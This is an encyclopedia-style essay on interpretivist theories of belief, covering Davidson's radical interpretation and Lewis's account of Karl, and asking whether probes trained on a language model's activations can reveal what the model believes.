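# Interpretivism about Belief and the Attempt to Read an AI's Beliefs from Its Internal States

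## What it means to read a belief from inside a machine, and why some philosophers object

Interpretivism, also called "interpretationism", is the view in the philosophy of mind that to believe something is to be correctly interpretable as believing it. On this view, the best overall interpretation of a subject, which on most versions means the best interpretation of the subject's behavior, determines what the subject believes. Philosophers developed the view in the 1970s, mainly with people in mind. It now bears on AI research, because researchers have built tools that they hope can read the beliefs of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, from the numbers inside it.

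Suppose a researcher gives a language model the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", copies some of the numbers the model computes while processing it, and feeds them to a second, much smaller model called a probe. The probe returns "true". Does that show that the language model believes that Paris is the capital of France? Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe probes as devices that "are meant to output the LLM's beliefs". They compare the procedure to scanning the brain of someone who is contemplating a claim and inferring from the scan alone whether the person believes it. An interpretivist has a reason to hesitate over this inference even if the probe never makes a mistake.

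### Belief, desire and disposition

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be the case, even without conviction or faith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. What one believes is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks there is a one in four chance of rain. A desire is also an attitude to a proposition, namely wanting it to be true.

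Beliefs and desires produce action only together. In an example from Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. If she had wanted tea, she would have stayed on the sofa despite having the same belief. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and think umbrellas help. Because no single action corresponds to a single belief, it is hard to define belief one proposition at a time.

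The philosopher Robert Stalnaker addressed the difficulty with a pair of definitions, which *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes. Roughly, a subject desires something if it is disposed to act in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. It believes something if it is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if that belief and all its others were true. Each definition depends on the other, so anyone working out a subject's beliefs has to work out its desires at the same time.

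A disposition is a tendency that something can have without showing it. Salt is soluble even while it sits dry in a jar. Most beliefs are like that. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that he believes Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. Philosophers call a belief occurrent when it is active in the person's mind.

Some readers will object to saying that a machine has beliefs. For them, Chalmers suggests a thinner vocabulary, in which even a thermostat has a goal and a representation of the temperature, and nothing follows about minds or consciousness. The problem of the probe remains in this vocabulary, because one still has to explain what makes it true that a system's model of the world includes Paris being the capital of France.

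### How a probe arrives at "true"

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and then transforms each token's vector separately. The numbers at any stage are called the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for each token that might come next. After "New Orleans is in", to use Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. Picking a likely token, adding it to the text and running the model again, over and over, produces writing.

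Activations differ from weights, the numbers set during training that determine how each layer transforms its input. Chalmers suggests that a network would encode its occurrent attitudes in activations and its dispositional ones in weights. Probes usually read activations. If he is right, a probe detects at most the judgment that a sentence triggers when the model processes it, and one has to infer the standing belief about Paris from how the model would respond on many occasions.

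To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements whose truth they already know, run each through the model, save the activations (often those of the final token at some middle layer) and fit a classifier that separates the true statements from the false. They keep some statements back to test it. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a model's activations consisted of just two numbers, and that four training sentences and one new sentence gave these invented values:

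| Sentence | Label | Activation | Activation minus the training mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome is the capital of Italy | true | (4, 3) | (2.5, −0.5) | 7 |
| Penguins are birds | true | (2, 5) | (0.5, 1.5) | 3 |
| Rome is the capital of Spain | false | (1, 2) | (−0.5, −1.5) | −3 |
| Penguins are fish | false | (−1, 4) | (−2.5, 0.5) | −7 |
| Paris is the capital of France | none: new sentence | (3, 3) | (1.5, −0.5) | 4 |

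The activations for the true sentences average (3, 4) and those for the false ones (0, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 1), the direction from the false sentences toward the true ones. A probe that uses this difference is the simplest of the four kinds compared in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), which calls it the mass-mean probe. It scores a sentence by subtracting the mean of the four training activations, (1.5, 3.5), from the sentence's activation, then multiplying the first number by 3 and the second by 1 and adding the results. The Paris sentence scores 3 × 1.5 + 1 × (−0.5) = 4. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−s) for a score s, converts this to a number between 0 and 1, here about 0.98. The probe classifies a sentence as true if that number is above 0.5.

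The second number in the toy example mostly tracks the topic, since sentences about penguins get high values and sentences about capitals get low ones. The probe gives it little weight. The most common kind of probe, logistic regression, uses the same formula, a sigmoid applied to a weighted sum, but finds the weights differently. It adjusts a set of initial weights step by step to reduce its errors on the training sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for instance, trains its probes this way for 1,000 steps on 70 percent of each dataset and tests them on the rest.

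The researcher assigned the labels in the second column by checking the facts about Rome and penguins, not the model's beliefs about them, so the probe learned to predict whether a sentence is true. Concluding anything about what the model believes requires a further assumption, that the model believes the truth on plain matters like capitals. This is reasonable for a system trained on so much text about capitals, but it doesn't come from the probe.

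A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations carry information about truth, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that trained probes often carry over to new kinds of sentence far better than the wording alone would allow. But a network may carry information that it never uses. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) therefore distinguish two conditions that an inner state must meet to count as representing something. The state must reliably carry the information, and the information must guide what the system goes on to do. A probe by itself can test only the first condition.

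Researchers test the second condition by changing an internal state and watching how the output changes. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark added the probe's arrow to the activations of false statements. In the toy example, adding (3, 1) to the average false sentence at (0, 3) gives the average true sentence at (3, 4). If the model encodes truth along that arrow, it should now treat the false statement as true. Marks and Tegmark scored the result on a scale where 0 means the change did nothing and 1 means the model labeled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true statements.

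Researchers can also ask the model directly, using a method called P(True), which *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) takes from earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues. The prompt asks whether a statement is correct (answer A) or incorrect (answer B), and the researcher compares the output probabilities of the two letters. If A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This score measures how the model is disposed to answer, so it is a behavioral measure. A probe reads the internal states that precede the answer, and its result can differ from the answer. Much of the interest in probes comes from that possibility, since Herrmann and Levinstein name detecting deception as one of the chief uses for a measure of belief.

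### Two accounts of what a belief is

Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have an inner state that carries that content and plays the role of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and then does not think about it for several days. While watching a video about molluscs with Kai's ten-year-old daughter, Kai remembers the fact and tells her. On the representationalist account, something in Kai's head represented that fact all along and caused the remark. A representation counts as a belief only if it is available for drawing conclusions and choosing means to ends, since one can also represent a proposition in order to doubt or imagine it. By the Encyclopedia's estimate, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this view.

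A representationalist can take the probe roughly at face value, as a search for the internal state that is the belief. The search may fail, and the researcher still has to show that the model uses the state the probe finds, but a successful search would find the belief itself.

Interpretivists start from cases like that of Rudolfo, also from the Encyclopedia. He steps out of a spacecraft, his origin and physical makeup unknown, and settles into American life as a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, though nobody has any idea what is going on inside his head. For interpretivists, that judgment needs no confirmation from a scan. *Superficialism About Belief* gives a more extreme example, an entity of solid balsa wood that would always outwardly act and react just as a person with a certain belief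 does. Such an entity is presumably physically impossible, but on the views in question it would have the belief, because inner workings matter only through the behavior they support. Mandelbaum and Ballarini compare beliefs, understood this way, to personality traits, since a person can be extraverted without any one particular internal state making them so.

Dispositionalism, the view that a belief is a set of dispositions, is closely related to interpretivism. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find that dispositionalist views that leave out conscious feeling differ from interpretivism mainly in emphasis.

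Two language models could give the same answers to every possible question about France but produce them differently. One has a compact internal state that represents Paris as the capital and contributes to all its answers. The other reaches the same answers through many unrelated processes. A representationalist can say that only the first model believes that Paris is the capital. An interpretivist who goes by behavior alone has to say that both models believe it or that neither does.

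An obvious objection to judging beliefs by behavior is that people can hide what they believe. A Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong may keep quiet and do nothing that reveals the opinion. Interpretivists can answer by distinguishing observed behavior, the sample somebody has seen, from total behavior, which is everything the subject does and would do in all relevant circumstances. The Muscovite's total behavior includes what they would say if it became safe to speak.

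### What makes a belief so, and what is only a sign of it

The ballots cast in an election make one candidate the winner, or as philosophers say, they constitute the victory. An exit poll is evidence about who has won. The poll may be excellent, and early on it may be the only evidence available, but it is wrong if it disagrees with a complete and honest count.

The same distinction divides theories of belief. Everyone agrees that acting as though P is good evidence that one believes P. The Encyclopedia asks whether being disposed, overall, to act that way is "tantamount to" believing P or "merely an outward sign" of it. For a representationalist, the inner state constitutes the belief, as ballots constitute an election result, and behavior is evidence of it, as a poll is. For an interpretivist who goes by behavior, the total pattern of behavior constitutes the belief, and anything found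 inside can at best be evidence of it. Observed behavior is evidence on both views. A researcher who has asked a model a hundred questions has a sample of its total behavior, and the sample can mislead.

Some interpretivists hold that having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it. Others make only the weaker claim that the two always go together, a distinction Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute to the philosopher William Child. On the weaker view, the belief could still be an inner state, which a probe might read directly. The objection to probes therefore depends on the stronger view.

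On the interpretivist view, a system has its beliefs because the best interpretation of its behavior attributes them to it. If that is right, an inner state counts as a sign of belief only because it matches that interpretation. A probe's result would then carry weight only as far as someone has checked it against behavior, so it could not serve as independent evidence of what a model believes or overrule the behavior when the two conflict.

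In the draft *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods for finding beliefs "under the hood" are too fragile and that such work needs to be grounded in behavior. Better engineering might fix that fragility, but the interpretivist's objection would apply even to a probe that wasn't fragile.

Herrmann and Levinstein instead argue that researchers should look for a language model's beliefs inside it. They observe that one can find out which of two things a person thinks more likely by offering a dollar if the one is true or a dollar if the other is, and seeing which offer the person takes. A language model cannot collect the dollar, and its behavior is mostly text, but researchers can inspect and alter every number inside it. Their point about limited behavior is weaker for language agents, which wrap a model in software for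 memory and planning, though their point about access still holds. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a language agent in a simulated town whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party and who invited every resident, which gives an interpreter a good deal of behavior to work from.

The objection draws on Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis. Davidson asked what an interpreter could learn about a stranger's beliefs from speech and conduct alone. Dennett held that having beliefs means behaving in ways that others can predict by treating the believer as a rational agent. Lewis was also concerned with interpretation but, as Chalmers stresses, he gave his interpreter all the physical facts about the subject, including those inside the head, so his view is hard to use against probing for beliefs.

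## Davidson: beliefs are found by interpreting what a speaker says and does

Donald Davidson (1917–2003), an American philosopher, wanted to explain what meaning and belief are without taking either notion for granted. He asked how an interpreter could come to understand a speaker without a dictionary or any prior knowledge of the speaker's beliefs, desires or meanings. He called this radical interpretation. It is a thought experiment, not an account of how children or linguists learn a language. As Ludwig explains in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, Davidson removes the usual aids to see what patterns a speaker's behavior must contain if anyone is to interpret it. Davidson thought such an interpreter could discover everything there is to know about a speaker's beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* quotes him as denying any "underlying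 mental reality" whose laws one could study apart from interpretation.

### Kurt and the rain

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson describes a man named Kurt who utters "Es regnet". Anyone who knows German knows that Kurt has said that it is raining. Davidson asks what evidence could support that conclusion for someone who doesn't know German.

Davidson's interpreter starts from the fact that Kurt holds certain sentences true at certain times, since Kurt's beliefs and the meanings of his words are still to be discovered. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas note in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, an interpreter can know that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing which truth it expresses. Davidson adapted the idea from his teacher W. V. O. Quine. In Quine's version, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*,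 a translator hears a stranger say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She then asks "Gavagai?" when another rabbit is in view, and again when an owl is, and records whether the stranger assents or dissents.

Suppose that an interpreter follows Kurt for four days and makes these (invented) notes, then tries out two guesses about what "Es regnet" means:

| Occasion | Near Kurt | Holds "Es regnet" true? | If it means "It is raining" | If it means "The sun is shining" |
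|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday noon | Rain falls on his umbrella | yes | no error | thinks the sun is shining while he stands in the rain |
| Saturday night | Dry | no | no error | no error |
| Sunday noon | Full sun | no | no error | fails to notice the sun |
| Monday noon | Rain outside, Kurt in a windowless room | no | unaware of the rain | no error |
| Tuesday noon | Dry and overcast, a hose sprays his window | yes | takes the spray for rain | thinks the sun is shining under a gray sky |

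The Saturday noon entry alone does not settle the question. Kurt holds the sentence true because of both what it means and what he believes about the weather. If it means that it is raining, he believes that it is raining, but if it means that the sun is shining, he believes that the sun is shining and is badly wrong. Davidson called holding a sentence true "a vector of two forces". An interpreter who knew either the meaning or the belief could infer the other, but the radical interpreter starts with neither. This interdependence is the central problem of *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974).

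Davidson's solution is to make an assumption about belief and use it to work out meaning. The interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly right about what goes on around him, so that his beliefs about his surroundings concern whatever regularly prompts them. "Es regnet" is then probably about rain. Kurt can still make mistakes under this assumption. The rain reading has him ignorant or wrong on two of the five occasions, and the sun reading has him wrong on three, so the count alone hardly separates them. But nobody can explain the three mistakes on the sun reading, while the two lapses on the rain reading are easy to understand, because nobody can see the weather from a windowless room and a hose on a windowpane sounds and looks like rain.

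### The principle of charity and McGinn's attack on it

The principle of charity is the assumption that a subject is largely rational and largely right, or wrong only in understandable ways. Quine had used a milder version as a maxim for translators, who should suspect a translation that makes the speakers assert startlingly false things. Davidson made charity a condition of interpreting anyone, including one's neighbors. In a 1986 essay collected in the posthumous *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) warns against confusing the principle with the moral advice to take a generous view of other people. Whether we follow that advice or ignore it, we must already have made sense of what the other person thinks.

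Ludwig separates two parts of the principle of charity, a distinction Davidson came to make. The principle of coherence requires the interpreter to find the speaker mostly consistent and mostly reasonable in acting on beliefs and desires. Ludwig bases this principle on what it is to be an agent, since beliefs and desires explain conduct only where they fit together. The principle of correspondence is the assumption that Kurt is mostly right about his surroundings. It is justified because no interpreter could use the weather to work out what Kurt means without it.

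Psychologists have challenged the coherence part with experiments. In one, college students see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards they need to turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on its other side. The answer is E and 4, but many choose E and 5. Ludwig replies that the experimenter can identify this mistake only by assuming that the students are sensible in many other ways, for example that they understood the instructions, wanted to comply and knew what a vowel is.

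Colin McGinn attacked the correspondence part in *Charity, Interpretation, and Belief* (1977). He argued that an interpreter could hold belief steady just as well by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are false. If Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it rains, and the interpreter assumes that he is always wrong about the weather, the interpreter will take the sentence to mean that it is not raining. This also breaks the circle between belief and meaning, so the need to break it is no reason to assume that the speaker's beliefs are true.

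McGinn is right that the circle alone doesn't justify charity, but a defender of Davidson can follow the uncharitable reading further. On that reading, Kurt opens his umbrella whenever he thinks the sky is dry, so the interpreter must give him a strange desire or a strange belief about umbrellas. He watches water fall on his sleeve and believes that none is falling. After enough of this, it is no longer clear that his beliefs are about rain. Davidson argues in *Mental Events* that massive error erodes the background of true belief against which a mistake can count as a mistake. This answer supports charity only as a rule about a person's beliefs taken together. A person may be wrong about nearly everything about the stars and still have beliefs about them, because the stars are what he is looking at. Davidson can allow that, since he holds that the limits on intelligible error are vague and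 rule out no particular mistake in advance.

The answer to McGinn relies on holism, the claim that beliefs can be ascribed only together, as parts of a whole pattern of attitudes. To believe that it is raining, Kurt must also believe that rain is wet, that it falls from above, and that it stops. Davidson uses the belief that there is life on Mars to illustrate why defining beliefs in terms of behavior always fails. One might define having this belief as answering "Yes" when asked "Is there life on Mars?" That works only if the person understands English, meant to make the sound, and made it as an answer to the question. Each attempt to fix the definition adds another condition about the person's mind. So although Davidson took behavior as his evidence, he was not a behaviorist, because he denied that talk of beliefs could be translated into talk of movements and sounds.

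### A theory that covers sentences Kurt has never uttered

Kurt can utter and understand indefinitely many sentences, and the interpreter can't correlate each of them with the weather. What the interpreter needs is a finite theory from which the meaning of any sentence follows. Davidson took its form from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to define truth for formal languages. A tiny piece of the theory for Kurt's German might have three clauses:

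- "Es regnet" is true, as Kurt speaks it at a time, if and only if it is raining near him at that time.
- "Es schneit" is true, as Kurt speaks it at a time, if and only if it is snowing near him at that time.
- Two sentences joined by "und" make a true sentence if and only if both are true.

These imply that "Es regnet und es schneit" is true if and only if it is raining and snowing near Kurt. The interpreter can check that prediction the next time it sleets. If Kurt also held this sentence true on days when it only rained, the clause for "und" would be wrong, and the interpreter would have to revise the interpretation of every other sentence containing "und". The interpretation of a few words therefore depends on many observations.

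Tarski took translation for granted and used it to define truth, whereas Davidson took truth as understood and used it to arrive at meaning. According to Ludwig, Davidson claimed that once an interpreter has confirmed a truth theory from public evidence, "is true if and only if" can be replaced with "means that". The interpreter can then also identify Kurt's beliefs, because each sentence that he holds true expresses something he believes. Davidson accepted that more than one theory may fit all the evidence.

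### Starting from preferences

A speaker either holds a sentence true or doesn't, but belief comes in degrees and produces action only together with desire. In his later work, which he called a unified theory of thought, meaning and action, Davidson therefore took as his starting evidence which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true. Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, includes both kinds of evidence, referring to the sentences a speaker "holds true, or prefers true" in given circumstances.

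The unified theory draws on the decision theories of Frank Ramsey and Richard Jeffrey. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average of the desirabilities of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely the person thinks each is. Suppose an outing is worth 10 to Kurt if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, and an afternoon in the museum is worth 6. If he gives rain a probability of 0.3, the outing is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so he prefers it to the museum. If he gives rain a probability of 0.5, the outing is worth 5, so he prefers the museum.

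Someone who sees Kurt choose the museum can't yet tell whether he expects rain or just doesn't much like outings. He would make the same choice if an outing were worth 5 to him in any weather. When the sky clears, he will switch to the outing if he had expected rain, but not if he doesn't much like outings. Each choice depends on both belief and desire, and the interpreter separates them by watching how choices change with circumstances, much as the notes on the weather separate belief from meaning.

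Ramsey and Jeffrey leave out a third unknown, what the person takes the options to be. Davidson thought that the standard tests of decision theory all rely on language, so that an experimenter who describes the options in words has already assumed an interpretation. Suppes, who had run several experiments on decision making with Davidson more than two decades earlier, disputes this in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* (1985). He holds that one can test decision theory without interpreting anyone's speech.

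Charity applies to preferences as well. If Kurt preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, someone could keep swapping him one option for another indefinitely, charging him a penny each time. An interpreter who seems to have found such a pattern will usually conclude that Kurt changed his mind, or that there were more distinct options than there first appeared to be.

### Why only public evidence?

Quine admitted only behavior as evidence because he thought the speaker's dispositions to assent and dissent are all the facts there are about translation. Davidson's reason is that people use language to communicate, and a hearer has nothing to go on except what speakers do and what happens around them. If the meaning of "Es regnet" depended on something no hearer could detect, Kurt's words would be of no use to him. Ludwig quotes Davidson's summary that "public availability is a constitutive aspect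 of language".

Ludwig doubts that this is enough. For Kurt's German to be a means of communication, it has to be intelligible to people who have mostly true beliefs, think much as he does about their surroundings and can say roughly the same things. Davidson needs the much stronger claim that any possible speaker could interpret Kurt correctly, in any circumstances, from public evidence alone. Besides this evidence, real interpreters know that Kurt is a human being with a body and senses like theirs, and can guess what he is likely to be thinking. It is unclear why they should not use this knowledge.

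Davidson's defenders can reply that the restriction concerns what settles the meaning of Kurt's words, not how anyone may find it out. An interpreter may use general knowledge of human psychology, or even a brain scan, as long as full observation of Kurt's conduct would confirm the result. With this reply the restriction no longer seems arbitrary, but the strong claim remains unproved. Without that claim, there could be facts about Kurt's mind that no possible observer could recover. Lewis, for example, gave his interpreter all the physical facts as data.

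The argument is also mainly about language, and it applies to belief only if having beliefs requires having a language. Davidson thought it does. When a dog barks up an oak, nothing it does seems to settle whether it thinks that a cat went up the tree or that a furry animal with whiskers went up the oak. Davidson concluded that only speakers show a rich enough pattern of behavior to have beliefs, though he admitted that the argument was not conclusive. Suppes thinks it is plainly wrong. A crawling child, he says, develops beliefs about what it can and can't do long before it has mastered any language. If Suppes is right, the public nature of language doesn't show that belief is public too. Whether belief requires language matters less for a language model, because most of what the model produces is words.

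### Laws, correlations and the brain

In *Mental Events* (1970) Davidson argued that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. He began with three claims that seem to conflict: mental events cause physical events and are caused by them, every causal relation falls under a strict law, and no strict laws can be used to predict or explain mental events. Davidson's solution, anomalous monism, is that every mental event that causes or is caused by a physical event is itself a physical event. Whether a law covers an event depends on how the event is described. Kurt's coming to believe that it is raining, for example, is a physical event that falls under a strict law when described in physical terms but not when described as a belief.

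Davidson argued against strict psychophysical laws by comparing the ascription of beliefs to the measurement of length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third. If three rods seemed to break this rule, we would doubt the measurements or the rigidity of the rods, because without the rule there is no such thing as length. Rationality plays a similar part in ascribing beliefs. As evidence comes in, the interpreter has to keep adjusting the whole set of attitudes ascribed to Kurt so that he continues to make sense. A description of Kurt's neurons doesn't have to meet this standard, so Davidson concluded that no exact law can connect the two kinds of description.

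Davidson accepts that the brain can be a good guide to belief. If a certain kind of mental event has usually accompanied a certain kind of physical event, he says, that is often good reason to expect the same in further cases, "roughly in proportion". He denies only that such a generalization could be made indefinitely more precise while still being stated in terms of beliefs. A probe that is 98 percent accurate relies on the kind of correlation he allows, so *Mental Events* doesn't show that probes are unreliable.

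On Davidson's view, the demand for rationality can overrule a reliable instrument in a particular case. *Belief, Rationality and Psychophysical Laws* describes an imaginary "cerebroscope" that shows a certain brain state whenever its subjects believe that rhubarb is nourishing. Davidson would compare this correlation to the one between rooks and small wooden towers. Even if every rook so far has been a small wooden tower, a rook could have another shape, because the rules of chess determine what a rook is. Similarly, if the brain state appeared in someone who couldn't reasonably hold the belief, the interpreter should refuse to ascribe it.

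The paper answers with a dilemma about what "rational" means. If it means fully rational, with consistent beliefs and every consequence drawn, then real people constantly fall short, and a reading that shows someone to be inconsistent is no reason to distrust the instrument. If it means only the minimum that any thinker satisfies, then a physical system could have that minimum built into its organization. The philosopher Brian Loar listed fifteen constraints of this kind, among them that someone who believes "not (p or q)" believes neither p nor q. An instrument designed to detect states that obey the constraints would never report a belief that violated them.

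The dilemma weakens Davidson's argument, though Loar's instrument is a special case. Its designer would find the states by checking that they relate to one another as beliefs do, and so would do much of the interpreting before anyone used the instrument. The truth probe built from true and false sentences about capitals and penguins has no such check, because it is trained to classify sentences one at a time.

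Suppes raises a different objection, that Davidson compares psychology with an idealized physics. Fundamental physics is statistical, and psychology also has statistical laws that follow from a theory. In one model of how children learn a mathematical concept, a child guesses correctly with probability p until it learns the concept, which happens with probability c on each trial. The chance of a correct answer on trial n is then 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)^(n−1). With p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, it rises from 0.50 on the first trial to 0.80 on the fifth and 0.93 on the tenth. This is a legitimate law about something close to belief, but it doesn't count against Davidson's claim about psychophysical laws because it relates learning to answers, not to the brain.

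### A man whose workings are fully known

In *The Material Mind* (1973), Davidson imagines that scientists know everything about the physical workings of the human body and have built an artificial man to match. He says this knowledge would not shorten the work of interpreting the artificial man, and that the scientists would have to interpret him as they would anyone else. Suppes calls the essay a classic and agrees with its conclusion that psychology does not reduce to the physical sciences in any important sense, though he complains that Davidson proves nothing in detail.

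*Representation and Interpretation* (1990) gives a reason. Davidson supposes that the builder has copied a real person molecule by molecule. The builder may know every neurological and physical fact about the copy and still have no idea what it thinks, because no definition or law leads from the builder's concepts to the concepts of belief and desire. Knowing a computer's program doesn't help either, because a program specifies operations on symbols without specifying what the symbols stand for. Its designer may intend some element to represent a dog, but that alone doesn't make the element represent a dog for the machine.

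So complete physical knowledge doesn't by itself amount to knowledge of beliefs. But suppose the scientists have spent a month interpreting the artificial man and recording his brain. Nothing in Davidson's story prevents them from using the recordings to identify his beliefs more quickly in the second month, and *Mental Events* gives reason to expect some success. Interpretation has to come first, but the story doesn't show that the scientists must always rely on it alone.

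### What text alone leaves out

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed asking whether a computer could pass for a person in a typed conversation, instead of whether machines can think. Davidson examined the proposal in *Turing's Test* (1990). He simplified the test by dropping the human competitor, so that an interrogator questions a single object and must decide whether it thinks.

Suppose the object answers in flawless English and seems to know about the world. Davidson grants that this is no accident and that thought must lie behind the answers, but the thought could be the programmer's. The programmer may have connected the words with things and given the object only rules for connecting words with other words. Kurt's interpreter could see the rain, but the screen hides from the interrogator how the object's words depend on events that both of them could observe, so the interrogator can't tell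 whose thought lies behind the answers.

Davidson wrote that Turing's test fails "because it does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed," whereas critics often accuse Turing of relying too much on outward behavior. He proposed bringing the object into the open and watching it deal with things, people and the interrogator. A Davidsonian who finds a chat transcript inadequate would therefore first ask to see more of what the system does in the world, while a researcher who uses probes would ask for its activations.

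Davidson also thought that present conduct isn't entirely enough, because meaning requires a certain history. Suppose someone learned the word "dog" only from cogs, imaginary creatures that look exactly like dogs. If he then says "That's a dog" of a dog, he has made a mistake, although his dispositions match ours. Davidson concluded that a computer with no experience of dogs can't mean dog by "dog". We can take a person's history for granted, but we have to be told a machine's history or watch it unfold.

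The requirement is hard to state in a way that excludes language models without also excluding people. Most of what anyone believes about squid or the American Civil War comes from other people's words. Davidson asks only that a thought about squid trace back causally "somehow" to actual squid, and the sentences a language model trains on were mostly written by people who had dealings with the things they described. Davidson could answer that someone who reads about squid has also touched water and eaten fish, while a model trained purely on text has had contact only with text. This is a real difference, but it is smaller for systems that take in images or act on their surroundings.

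Another of his arguments has weakened with time. In *Representation and Interpretation*, he wrote that a computer that reports that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays doesn't know this, since it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Current language models can answer questions about flights, days of the week and much more. Davidson saw no reason in principle why an artifact could not think, provided that it resembled a person in important ways, had an appropriate history, and could be understood by a human interpreter.

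## Lewis: all the physical facts count, including the ones inside

Davidson's interpreter watches Kurt and the weather. David Lewis (1941–2001), an American philosopher who taught at Princeton, gave his interpreter every physical fact about the subject, down to the particles in his head. Stalnaker writes in *Lewis on Intentionality* that Lewis first set out his account in response to Davidson. Stalnaker calls it the most developed "internalist" strategy he knows of, meaning one that tries to explain what thoughts are about by starting from what goes on inside the thinker.

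### Karl as a physical system

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation* (also the title of a paper by Davidson), imagines that we want to know a man named Karl as a person. We know nothing about his beliefs, his desires or the meanings of his words, but we know everything about him as a physical system. Lewis calls these facts P. They include how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, the masses and charges of his particles, and his whole physical history. They also include facts about cause and effect, including what Karl would have done if things had gone differently. The problem is to work out from P what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

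"Everything else" consists of Karl's beliefs and desires as expressed in our language, his beliefs and desires as expressed in his own, and the meanings of his sentences. If Karl speaks Pig Latin, for example, we want to know both whether he believes that snow is white and whether "owsnay isyay itewhay" expresses something he believes. These are separate questions until we know what the sentence means.

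Nobody could ever possess P, and Lewis doesn't suppose that anyone could. The all-knowing interpreter is only a vivid way of posing his question, "how do the facts determine these facts?" In the earlier comparison with an election, this is like asking what counts as winning, whereas asking how we might find out Karl's beliefs is like asking how to run a good poll. Lewis assumes that P settles Karl's mind as far as anything does, so two physically identical Karls could not have different beliefs.

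For a language model, the counterpart of P would include its weights, its activations, its training history and what it would output for any input. A developer can come much closer to knowing all this about a model than anyone can about a person.

### Six principles

The constraints that connect P to Karl's mind come from what Lewis calls our general theory of persons, the everyday understanding of how beliefs, desires, perception and action are related. The theory partly defines its own terms, so something counts as Karl's system of beliefs, desires and meanings only if it more or less conforms to the theory. Lewis lists six principles and admits that some may be redundant and others may be missing.

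| Principle | What an interpretation of Karl has to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Charity | He believes and desires what he ought to, given the life he has led |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does |
| Truthfulness | He and his conversation partners try to utter sentences only when they are true, and expect this of one another |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules yields the meanings of all his sentences |
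| Manifestation | What he could be brought to say is normally what he believes, unless he has a reason for deception or secrecy |
| Triangle | He has the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Lewis improves on a crude version of Charity, which would have Karl believe whatever we believe, by allowing for Karl's evidence. There should be some common method of learning from experience that would lead to roughly our beliefs given our evidence, and to roughly Karl's given his. If every swan Karl has seen was black, a charitable interpreter has him believe that swans are black, because we would have made the same mistake in his place. Similarly, some common set of basic values should yield our desires when combined with our beliefs, and Karl's when combined with his. The match need only be approximate, because upbringing also affects people in other ways,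 such as whether Karl learned to like raw eel. Lewis answers the complaint that this measures Karl by our own opinions by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

Rationalization concerns what Karl does. Lewis states it with decision theory, which Davidson also used. Of all the things Karl's body could do at a given moment, the one it does should have the highest expected utility, or tie for the highest, according to the beliefs and desires ascribed to him.

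Suppose a bus approaches and Karl's arm goes up. Stopping his own bus is worth 10 to him, flagging down the wrong one is worth −1 because it embarrasses him, and leaving his arm down is worth 0. If he is 80 percent sure that the bus is his, raising his arm has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7.8, so this interpretation passes. If he thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that it is, the expected utility is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.45, so he should have left his arm down and the interpretation fails.

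But an interpreter could keep the 0.05 by assigning Karl a stronger desire. If catching the bus is worth 30 to him, raising his arm has an expected utility of 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × (−1) = 0.55, which is again better than 0. So rationalization alone can't decide between a confident Karl and a desperate one. Charity can help, because if the right number is in plain view on the front of the bus, anyone with that evidence would be fairly sure that the bus was his.

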